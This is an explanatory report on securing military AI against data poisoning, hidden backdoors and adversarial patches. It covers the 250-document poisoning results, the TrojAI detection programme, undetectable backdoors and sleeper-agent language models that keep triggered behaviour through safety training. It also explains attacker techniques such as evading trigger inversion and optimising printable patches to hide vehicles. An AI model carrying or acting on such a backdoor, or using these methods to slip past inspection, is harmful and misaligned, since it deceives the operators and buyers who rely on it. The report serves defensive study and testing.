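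The team chose gibberish, a mild harm, because they could measure it straight after pretraining, before a model has learned to refuse dangerous requests. They showed a more harmful backdoor only in fine-tuning, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their percentage of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

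Souly and colleagues did not carry out a complete attack. Developers normally train a pretrained model further to make it helpful and safe, and they did not test whether their backdoors survive a realistic version of this training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They describe earlier results on survival as inconclusive; in one, a gibberish backdoor outlasted two common kinds of later training. They also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to get the documents past the filters that developers apply to web text, and a page half full of random tokens is easy to filter out.

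### A count instead of a percentage

Earlier work assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents needed at 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
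| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, larger models are easier to poison, because they draw on more sources and the attacker needs no more documents. Larger models would be safer if the percentage mattered, since few attackers can place 155,000 documents. It is unknown whether 250 documents would still be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

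The simplified tank detector suggests why clean data offers so little protection. Adding more clean images would not have undone the change to its weight for the yellow square. A real network is less neatly organized, which may be why clean training does weaken a backdoor somewhat.

Random audits are almost useless at this scale. If the clean documents average 1,000 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contain about 260 million documents, and roughly one in a million is poisoned. Inspectors would have to read about 3.1 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document.

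The result also affects how to interpret the military detector experiments. MilCivVeh is so small that poisoning 40% of it took fewer than 600 pictures. The experiments didn't vary the dataset's size, so they don't show whether the same number of poisoned pictures would also be enough among 100,000 clean ones.

### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make a poison work that had failed without it. They told a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists, so the 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction.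 After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poison alone had no such effect, and twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

Number lists can pass on a habit in this way only between models that start from the same parameters. Another of their experiments doesn't require shared starting parameters and is closer to the drone. They took a small network that could already read handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label "7", together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Without the patch, the rate was at most 0.3%. The patch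 nearly always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the added clean images, so those images mainly spread the backdoor to digits the attacker never poisoned.

The probable reason is that the patch and the digits 0 to 4 always appear together in the poisoned images, so the network can attribute the label "7" to either. Clean images of the same digits rule out the digits and leave the patch. Clarke and colleagues put this into a regression model, in which the share of the planted behaviour that appears with the trigger is

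L = 1 / ( 1 + r/P + r/(k + m·C) )

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The match m runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data just like the poison but without the trigger. The constants r and k set the penalty for changing the model's response to the trigger and to the task. With r = 1,500, k = 50 and P = 5,000, L is about 3% when the clean data is absent or unrelated, and about 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. These figures resemble the German result, but they are weak evidence for the explanation because the team picked the constants for illustration. The formula also fails to account for a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, which learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

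Apart from the digit network, the experiments used two small language models, mostly with one name as the trigger, and none involved pretraining. They still undermine one way to check a contractor's dataset, which is to train a trial model on it alone and look for odd behaviour. The trial model may behave normally, and the buyer may then create the backdoor by adding its own clean images to the dataset. The buyer should therefore train the trial model on the same mixture of data as the final product. Screening the examples isn't enough either, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

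### Why military buyers inherit the problem

Military buyers can rarely test the data a commercial model was trained on, because they have no access to it, but they are adopting such models quickly. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy their AI on classified networks. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that a pilot programme had already brought Anthropic's language model, Claude, onto the military's classified systems. The US manual for operational and live fire testing of AI-enabled systems excludes generative AI, so it offers little help in testing these models.

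Some of this software supports decisions about whom to attack. According to *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026), the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting in the conflict with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists data poisoning among the ways such systems could fail, with consequences such as mistaking civilians for military targets.

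Even the gibberish backdoor could be useful to an enemy. Suppose a planning assistant reads intercepted messages along with the drone's reports. An enemy who had planted a trigger phrase years earlier could send it by radio on the morning of an offensive, and the assistant's summaries would turn to nonsense. The staff would notice at once and could go back to working by hand, but they would lose time just as the offensive began. A backdoor that quietly omitted one unit from every summary would be much worse, though nobody has shown that 250 documents could plant one.

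One poisoned model can also affect many buyers. If ten contractors fine-tune the same public network, all ten products may carry its backdoor, and comparing the products would not reveal it. *Mind the Gap* (2024) concludes that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt. Doing so would remove this route of attack, but few projects can manage without pretrained models.

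### Have states poisoned training data?

Bresnick and Probasco argue that data will become a military target. As armed forces come to rely on AI to analyze large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy. Civilians use much of the same data, so this could harm them too.

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, calls on the United States to covertly poison adversaries' AI, for example so that their drones misidentify American vehicles. Conti considers a compromised engineer on the other side the surest and riskiest method. In *Year Ahead 2026* (Articles of War, 2026), the legal scholar Samuel White points out that poisoning has to happen before training and therefore mostly in peacetime, when the law of armed conflict does not yet apply. For testers, this means that even images collected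 years before a war may be poisoned.

There is much less evidence that a state has done this. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four main cases, but only one, Russia's Pravda network, involves a state. Ordinary users corrupted the Tay chatbot, and the cases about web-scale image collections and doses of the drug warfarin come from research. Hershkovitz also writes that investigators have traced several attacks on public model repositories to state-aligned contractors and similar intermediaries, but does not name the attacks there and cites mainly technical papers.

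The Pravda network consists of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to figures cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network seemed aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, as Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

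Later studies give very different figures, partly because they asked different questions:

- *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots with 13 prompts and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, nearly always after a narrow question that reputable media had not covered. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation.
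- Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of cases, compared with 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of those citations, and open Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest.
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose contested topics with little mainstream coverage. Two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers.

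These chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, and according to the studies, most of the effect comes from that search. A false article found this way can spoil an answer without changing any of the model's parameters. Blocking the site in the search tool ends the article's effect, but it would not remove poison from the training data. The studies therefore show that Russia can get propaganda into some answers, but not that it has poisoned a model's training, and none of them concerns a military system. They report no backdoors, but this is weak evidence that none exist, because the auditors did not know what trigger to try, and a state that had planted an effective backdoor would keep it secret. A buyer has reason to include the attack in its threat model, but no basis for assigning it a probability.

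### What a buyer can ask for

Hershkovitz wants agencies to require controls to track where data comes from and whether anyone has altered it, while developers are building the dataset and the model and not only at deployment. One reason Hershkovitz gives is that detectors do little better than chance under realistic conditions. That claim rests largely on a single study of AI code generators, and some image-cleaning methods did far better in tests on small pictures. But those methods need the training data, which the buyer of a pretrained model usually doesn't have.

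A provenance record contains each data item's source, collection date, labeller and later changes, so developers can exclude sources they distrust. For example, the makers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, removed the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from their training data. Blocking known sites does not stop an attacker who uses a new site or edits a respected one. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, a source few developers would want to exclude.

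Signatures protect data and models from tampering after somebody has approved them. The supplier computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file does, and signs it with a secret key. The buyer recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. For the drone, this check should happen when the dataset arrives, when the developers download the pretrained network, and again before the aircraft loads its compressed model. It would expose a file that someone had swapped along the way, but not a backdoor from pretraining, because a supplier who had unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would sign the model in good faith.

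A bill of materials lists everything that went into the product. For the detector, it would name the pretrained network and its exact version, each dataset, the labelling contractor, the training code and software libraries, and the tool that compressed the model, with a hash for every file. It is mainly useful after delivery. If researchers find a backdoor in a public network two years later, a buyer with these lists can search them the same day for every affected system, instead of having to ask each contractor and trust the answers.

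Commercial developers may refuse to give details of their training data because they often treat it as a trade secret. The buyer can then ask for an independent audit of the records, or keep the model away from tasks where a hidden fault would be dangerous. Hershkovitz advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare to work with a system they no longer trust. For the drone, that means having a replacement ready. The contract should give the buyer the vehicle images, labels and training code, so that the buyer can fine-tune a different network if the first one turns out to be poisoned.

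## Inspecting a finished model for hidden triggers: the TrojAI programme

Developers who buy a pretrained network for the drone may get no training data, training code or useful answers from the supplier, which leaves them only the model itself to examine. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began paying teams to find out whether software can detect a backdoor under these conditions. It called the programme TrojAI, after "Trojan", another word for a backdoored model. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues but learns to classify anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian.

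### A blind test on thousands of models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme tested backdoor detectors. NIST and partner laboratories trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. In each round, they published some models and disclosed which had backdoors, so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the other models secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on the secret models in a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector had to return the probability that each model had a backdoor.

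This kept people from hunting for triggers by hand. Teams could still tune their detectors to the secret models by submitting repeatedly and watching the score, so NIST held back another set of models as a check. Several teams also met the target on that set in the first round, according to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020).

NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds that run from image classifiers in 2020 to object detectors in 2022 and language models in 2024. The triggers also became more varied. The first were coloured polygons on traffic signs. Some later ones worked only on one class of sign, in one position or in one colour, while others were filters that tinted the whole picture. In object detectors, a trigger could delete, add, move or relabel a bounding box. For one simulated robot, trained by reinforcement learning to steer using laser range readings,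 the trigger was other vehicles flanking or tailing it in formation, which made it drive at an obstacle instead of its target.

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model probability p of being poisoned, its penalty is −ln(p) when the model is poisoned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. Confident mistakes carry large penalties. Calling a clean model 90% likely to be poisoned adds a penalty of 2.3, and calling it 99.9% likely adds 6.9. Teams therefore spent much of their effort capping and rounding their probabilities. In a round on PDF malware, one team restricted its detector to two answers, 0 and 0.92, and got the round's lowest cross-entropy (0.147). Another submission separated poisoned from clean models better but scored worse (0.244).

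The programme eventually switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Liezenga and colleagues used for their image-screening tools, and applied it to whole models. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) set the pattern for image classifiers:

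1. Choose a label t that the attacker might want, such as "truck".
2. Take some clean images of other classes and lay the same pattern d over each of them. A mask m sets which pixels the pattern covers, so each image x becomes x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·d.
3. Adjust m and d to make the average of ℓ( f(x′; θ), t ) + λ·|m| small. The loss falls as more images come out as "truck", and the term λ·|m| penalises large patterns.
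4. Repeat this for every label. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor that leads to it.

The simplified tank detector shows why this works. With the backdoor in place, adding the yellow square lowers the score by 8, so the search soon finds it. A clean detector gives the square no weight, so the search has to cover much of the tank before the label changes.

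Trigger inversion also produces a candidate trigger that a tester can check. If the search returns a yellow square, the tester can print it, put it on a tank and fly the drone past to see whether it sets off the hidden behaviour.

The search is slow for object detectors because they return many boxes and any class might be the victim or the target. Older methods, including Neural Cleanse, needed about 50 hours to scan one detector, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, takes a few hundred seconds. It first picks the class pairs most likely to be involved, then concentrates on the boxes that respond most strongly.

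Text poses a different problem because one word cannot change gradually into another. PICCOLO, from the same group, replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. For large language models, the group searched for the planted output instead of the trigger. Its tool BAIT makes the model begin its answer with each possible token in turn and follows the most likely continuations over a set of ordinary prompts. If one opening leads to the same sentence with near certainty whatever the prompt, an attacker probably planted that sentence. This method suits backdoors that produce a fixed reply, but not one that makes a planning assistant leave one unit out of its summaries, since that backdoor has no fixed sentence to find.

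Most trigger inversion relies on the trigger being small and looking much the same each time, so image filters used as triggers, and triggers that adapt to the image, can evade it. Attackers can also train a model to resist inversion. Trigger inversion works partly because a slightly wrong version of a planted trigger still has some effect, which guides the search towards the exact one. The GRASP attack weakens that guidance while leaving the exact trigger effective.

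Clean models also complicate inspection, because many have weaknesses that nobody planted. TrojAI's evaluators optimised small patches for traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. Some patches on poisoned models reproduced the planted trigger. After the evaluators excluded those, the remaining patches worked about as well on clean models as on poisoned ones. A tester who finds a working patch has therefore found a real fault, but not necessarily one that someone planted.

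### Comparing the parameters

Weight analysis examines the suspect model's parameters without running the model. The tester collects many models known to be clean or poisoned, converts each one's parameters into a list of features, and trains an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups. The features may be simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest value and the spread, or the parameters themselves. The classifier then scores the suspect model, usually in seconds.

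One team detected poisoned models with little more than logistic regression. If all the models started from the same public network, the team subtracted that network's parameters to isolate the changes made in fine-tuning. It then kept the 1,000 numbers that best separated clean models from poisoned ones. The method achieved an AUC of 0.99 on the September 2022 image classifiers.

Models trained from scratch are harder to compare, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order. Sorting the parameters in each layer by size removes this difference. On one set of digit classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. Sorting can make detection worse for fine-tuned models, because their neurons are still in the original order and sorting discards useful information about position. For one design in the September 2022 round, it cut the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

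The method depends on having suitable example models. TrojAI's simpler image models each took 5 to 10 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so 200 examples for the drone would take 1,000 to 2,000 processor-hours. A defence ministry could train that many, but its staff would have to guess which kinds of backdoor to plant in them. An attacker can also spread a backdoor more thinly over the parameters of a larger model, and one who knows the method can adjust the parameters to look normal. A high score does not indicate what the trigger is, so the tester would not know what to put on a tank to activate the backdoor.

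### Results by round

The table shows the best AUC Reese and colleagues list for each family of methods in ten rounds. The trigger-inversion column includes some related tests that run the model without reconstructing a trigger.

| Task and date | Secret test models | Trigger inversion and related tests | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
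| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

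For the drone, the two object-detection rounds matter most. In August 2022 the models came from one dataset and two designs, and both families of methods did well. In February 2023 the datasets and designs varied. ODSCAN still reached 0.93, but the logistic-regression method that had scored 0.96 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. A buyer whose object detector has an unusual design and was trained on secret images faces conditions closer to those of the later round.

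The reinforcement-learning agents had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. Detectors measured how each part of the scene affected the agent's choice of action. Seeing lava made a clean agent less likely to move towards it, but did not have this effect on a poisoned agent. One of these detectors achieved an AUC of 0.98 on a new version of the grid without adjustment. The agents were much smaller than any that would fly a drone through real terrain.

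The perfect score on language models was measured on only twelve models. If six of them were clean and a detector raised no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. BAIT was also tested on its developers' own models. Across 125 models in all, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task.

Those twelve models also had unusually reliable triggers, because NIST admitted a poisoned model only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When evaluators tried the four perfect detectors on models with weaker triggers, the worst result was close to random guessing. Detectors from the August 2023 question-answering round did much better, with a median fall in AUC of less than 0.05. An enemy with many trucks to hide might accept a trigger that works half the time, so testers should include weak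 backdoors when they test a detector.

Detectors often learned features specific to one round's models. Some that did well on image classifiers from December 2020 did badly on those from February 2021, though one group's submissions generalised better with each round. In an August 2024 round on Windows malware, no detector met the evaluators' usual standard, and the five best had an average AUC of only 0.72. IARPA wanted software that could detect backdoors "quickly, accurately, and robustly" before deployment. The results support claims of speed and accuracy for familiar kinds of model, but give much less support for robustness.

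### What an alarm means

A buyer cannot work out from an AUC alone how many alarms will be false, because that depends on the threshold and on how common poisoned models are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If its scores for poisoned and clean models follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.96, as good as the best result on object detectors. Suppose also that one supplied model in a hundred is poisoned, though nobody knows the real share.

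Out of 1,000 models, 10 are poisoned and 990 are clean. The detector flags 9 of the poisoned models and 99 of the clean ones. In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(poisoned | alarm) = π·t / ( π·t + (1 − π)·f )

In this example, only 9 of the 108 flagged models are poisoned, or about 8%, and the rest are false alarms. A negative result is more reliable, since only one of the 892 unflagged models is poisoned, about 0.1%. If intelligence reports had already made sabotage as likely as not, the probability that a flagged model was poisoned would be 90%.

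If one model in a hundred is poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of all alarms to be correct. To be 95% confident that a detector's rate is that low, a tester would need to run it on about 330 clean models without a single false alarm. TrojAI's March 2021 test set, one of its largest, had only 252 clean models.

Running another detector on the flagged models would help less than it would if detectors made their mistakes independently. In that case, a second detector with the same error rates would leave about 8 poisoned and 10 clean models flagged by both, and the chance that a doubly flagged model was poisoned would rise to 45%. But in most of the first twelve rounds, half or more of the teams' best detectors misjudged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. These models had often had stronger adversarial training, which adds crafted inputs to the training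 data to make a model harder to deceive. A buyer who hardens the drone's detector this way might therefore see more false alarms.

A single alarm therefore justifies further investigation, but not accusing the supplier. The tester can try any recovered trigger on real vehicles or check the supplier's records. If another pretrained network is available, replacing the suspect one may cost less than determining whether it has a hidden trigger.

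### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors will not solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can add a hidden check to any classifier. The check looks for a valid digital signature in the fine detail of the input and changes the output if it finds one. A tester who can only query the model and lacks the secret key would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so if forgery is infeasible, no efficient black-box test can reveal the backdoor.

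A tester with white-box access might notice the added check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore built another backdoor for a simple type of model that relies on random numbers chosen before training. The attacker tampers only with those numbers. Even a tester who has the parameters and the training data cannot efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, provided a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. The proof does not extend to deep networks trained in the usual way, such as the drone's detector.

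The signature also has to reach the model almost unchanged. A planning assistant receives the exact text of a message, so an enemy could send it a signature by radio. A camera adds blur and noise, which would probably make a signature painted on a truck unusable.

These proofs assume that no algorithm can solve their underlying problems in polynomial time, meaning in a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A faster algorithm that still took longer than polynomial time would not disprove this assumption. A proof that P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, would disprove it, but whether P equals NP is still an open question.

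### Removing a backdoor

If testers cannot be sure of finding a backdoor, they can try to remove any backdoor from every model they receive. TrojAI turned to this approach in its last years, and Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as one influence.

Fine-tuning the model on clean data is the obvious method, but it weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor only slowly. Pruning deletes neurons that may belong to the backdoor, such as those that hardly respond to clean images. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) combined pruning with fine-tuning. SEAM, a more drastic method, first retrains the model on clean images with random labels to erase both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its original task, then restores that ability by retraining with correct labels.

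TrojAI scored removal by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If removing a backdoor cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 19% and accuracy drops from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, only the accuracy ratio counts.

In 2024, a simple pruning method scored 0.52 on image classifiers. The attack still worked on 24% of triggered images, and pruning reduced the accuracy of clean models to 51%, so a buyer who pruned every model as a precaution would ruin many good ones. A method from the research institute SRI corrected the network's internal signals as it ran, without changing its parameters. It cut attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. But SRI had trained its corrector on 288 similar networks, half of them poisoned, and gave it 300 reference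 images.

Hidden triggers were hard to remove from language models. On the late-2024 leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the attack working 66% of the time. NIST's example program, supplied to show teams how to package their work, scored 0.45. One team cut attack success to 41%, but its models got 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, no better than guessing.

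In *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), language models kept their backdoors through several standard kinds of safety training. Training against harmful behaviour sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Reese and colleagues conclude in their 2026 report that removing backdoors completely remains an unsolved problem.

TrojAI's evaluators knew every trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate before and after removal. A buyer with a suspect model from a supplier does not know the trigger and can measure only the change in accuracy. The buyer can, however, plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the removal method and measure how often the planted trigger still works. If the planted backdoor survives, the buyer has good reason to distrust the method, but even if it is removed, the method may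 leave a different kind of backdoor in the original.

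## Patches and camouflage against aerial object detectors

A pattern on a truck's roof can make a detector miss the truck, even if the detector has no backdoor. An enemy who has the model, or a similar one, can use it to search for such a pattern.

### Many small changes add up

The search relies on the gradient. For each value in an image, the gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

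x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ)

The attack changes every value in the image by the same small amount ε, increasing it where the gradient is positive and decreasing it where the gradient is negative. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They argued that this works because networks behave much like linear models, which are vulnerable whenever the input has enough values. Take a detector that decides between tank and truck with the score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the image's colour values, each between 0 and 1. A colour image of 320 by 320 pixels has 307,200 of them. If the weights have an average size of 0.001 and the attacker shifts every value by 0.02 in the harmful direction, the score falls by

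307,200 × 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 6.1

A tank that scored 4 now scores about −2, so the detector classifies it as a truck with 90% confidence. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only about 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out. A detector can therefore pass every test with ordinary camera noise and still fail against this attack.

### From pixels to a printed patch

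The enemy has to alter the vehicle rather than the image file, so it confines the change to a patch, where it can use any colours. The pattern also has to work from distances and angles that the enemy can't predict. The usual solution is expectation over transformation, which optimises one pattern over many simulated views.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, used this method against a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. Their software pasted a pattern P onto the cars in hundreds of aerial photographs, each time with a slightly different size, rotation, brightness and contrast, and with random noise. It then adjusted the pattern's colours to lower this sum:

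L(P) = (highest objectness score in the image) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

Objectness is the detector's confidence that a box contains any object, so lowering the highest score hides the cars instead of relabelling them. The non-printability score (NPS) measures how far the colours are from those a printer can produce. Total variation (TV) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ, and penalising it favours smoother shapes. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) varied the weight on TV for strips placed around a car. Without this penalty, the strips cut objectness by 33% on average. A weight of 1 raised the reduction to 81%, but a weight of 40 made the pattern almost uniform and lowered the reduction to 47%.

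Altitude removes detail from the pattern. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, express the loss as the number of printed dots that fall within one image pixel:

ρ = R·g / s

R is the number of dots across the patch, s is its width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A patch 2 m wide with 256 dots across, seen at 5.6 cm per pixel, gives ρ ≈ 7. Each pixel averages about seven dots in each direction, and the whole patch is 36 pixels wide. At twice the height with the same lens, it would be 18 pixels wide. A low viewing angle also squashes the pattern. From 30 degrees above the horizon, a patch on a flat roof appears half as deep as it does from directly overhead.

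Limiting a patch to printable colours did not consistently make it more effective. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then optimised one patch using only colours the printer could reproduce and another using a standard digital palette. The printable patch was more effective against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel, but less effective against two of four detectors.

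### Tests over real vehicles

Du and colleagues printed their patches and filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 m up, and from a drone at 60 m. One design was a 1.2 by 0.8 m sheet on the car's roof. The other was three 3.2 m strips on the ground around the car, so a driver could park between them without marking the vehicle. The table shows how much each design lowered the average objectness score.

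| Patch and scene | Optimised patch, inserted digitally | Random patch, inserted digitally | Optimised patch, printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof, street from 40 m | 71% | 29% | 66–80% |
| Ground strips, street from 40 m | 81% | 22% | 25–57% |
| Roof, car park from 60 m | 88% | 51% | 25–79% |

In the car park, the roof patch lowered a blue car's score by 79% in the shade but a white car's by only 25% in the sun. If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, a 79% drop takes it to about 0.19, well below the usual detection threshold of 0.5, while a 25% drop leaves it at about 0.68, and the detector still reports it. The ground strips worked better than the roof patch in the digital test on the street but worse when printed. Woo and Lee attribute this to small errors in placement, which matter less for the roof patch because it moves with the car.

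These conditions favoured the attacker, who had white-box access and optimised the patches on photographs of the same street and car park. Du and colleagues did not film any random patches, so their field results don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the roof. In the digital car-park test, random colours alone produced more than half of the drop.

Woo and Lee repeated the digital part of this work. Their field results are Du and colleagues' figures, so the two papers report only one field trial. Their new runs show how much a random-patch control matters. They measured the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that falls with both missed and false detections. A random patch on each roof lowered mAP from 56% to 20%, and an optimised patch lowered it to 6%.

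Both papers conclude that adding simulated weather to the optimisation doesn't help the attacker. That is true of the average objectness score, but the patches optimised with weather left the detector with a lower mAP in all six of Woo and Lee's comparisons. A tester who reports only the drop in confidence could therefore misjudge which patch is most dangerous, and should count missed vehicles too.

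Patches did much worse in a trial in the Californian desert. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, fixed patches 1.2 m square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others along its route. A drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from about 120 m. The patches had worked well in digital tests. On one detector, the larger patch cut mAP from 0.45 to zero, while a random patch of the same size cut it to 0.27. In the desert footage, the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

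The patches probably failed in the desert trial because they were printed at the wrong scale. The team had optimised some of them on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm, so a patch of 160 pixels corresponded to a square 48 m wide, but they printed it 40 times smaller. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack. Only one patch had been optimised for varying sizes, from half to double, whereas Du and colleagues matched the patch size in their simulation to that of the printed sheet. The trial is therefore good evidence that badly scaled patches fail, but only weak evidence about whether correctly scaled patches would work.

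*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research organisation RAND, describes the same trial slightly differently. In its account, the patches did disrupt the detectors at a height of about 30 m, causing them to draw two boxes on the Jeep instead of one, but the effect disappeared at greater heights. The patches were meant to create false detections and suppress nearby detections, so a split box did not count as a success in the technical paper.

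The newest field evidence is inconclusive. Shrestha and colleagues compared every patch with a control of the same size and found that most of the apparent success against detectors came from simply having an object on the roof. In simulation, the pattern itself added at most 2.6 percentage points to the success rate against the four detectors. Printed decals had no detectable effect in the physical test, but the test was small. It could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the decals may have worked as well as predicted or not at all.

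### Preparing an attack on a surrogate

Du and colleagues assumed the attacker had the detector itself. To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues attacked a small image classifier with the fast gradient sign method and varied what the attacker knew. White-box attacks cut the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. Attacks prepared on a surrogate model cut it to 10% if the attacker knew both the classifier's design and its training data, 15% with only the design, 16% with only the training data, and 18% with neither. Blurring the surrogate's training images, to imitate a different camera, raised accuracy by only two more percentage points.

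On this evidence, keeping only the parameters secret would gain the defender about two points, and also keeping the design and training data secret would raise the gain to about ten. Keeping spare models in case one is stolen could leave the defender worse off. When the team divided the training data among three models, each scored only 10% to 12% under the black-box attack, because training on less data had made them weaker.

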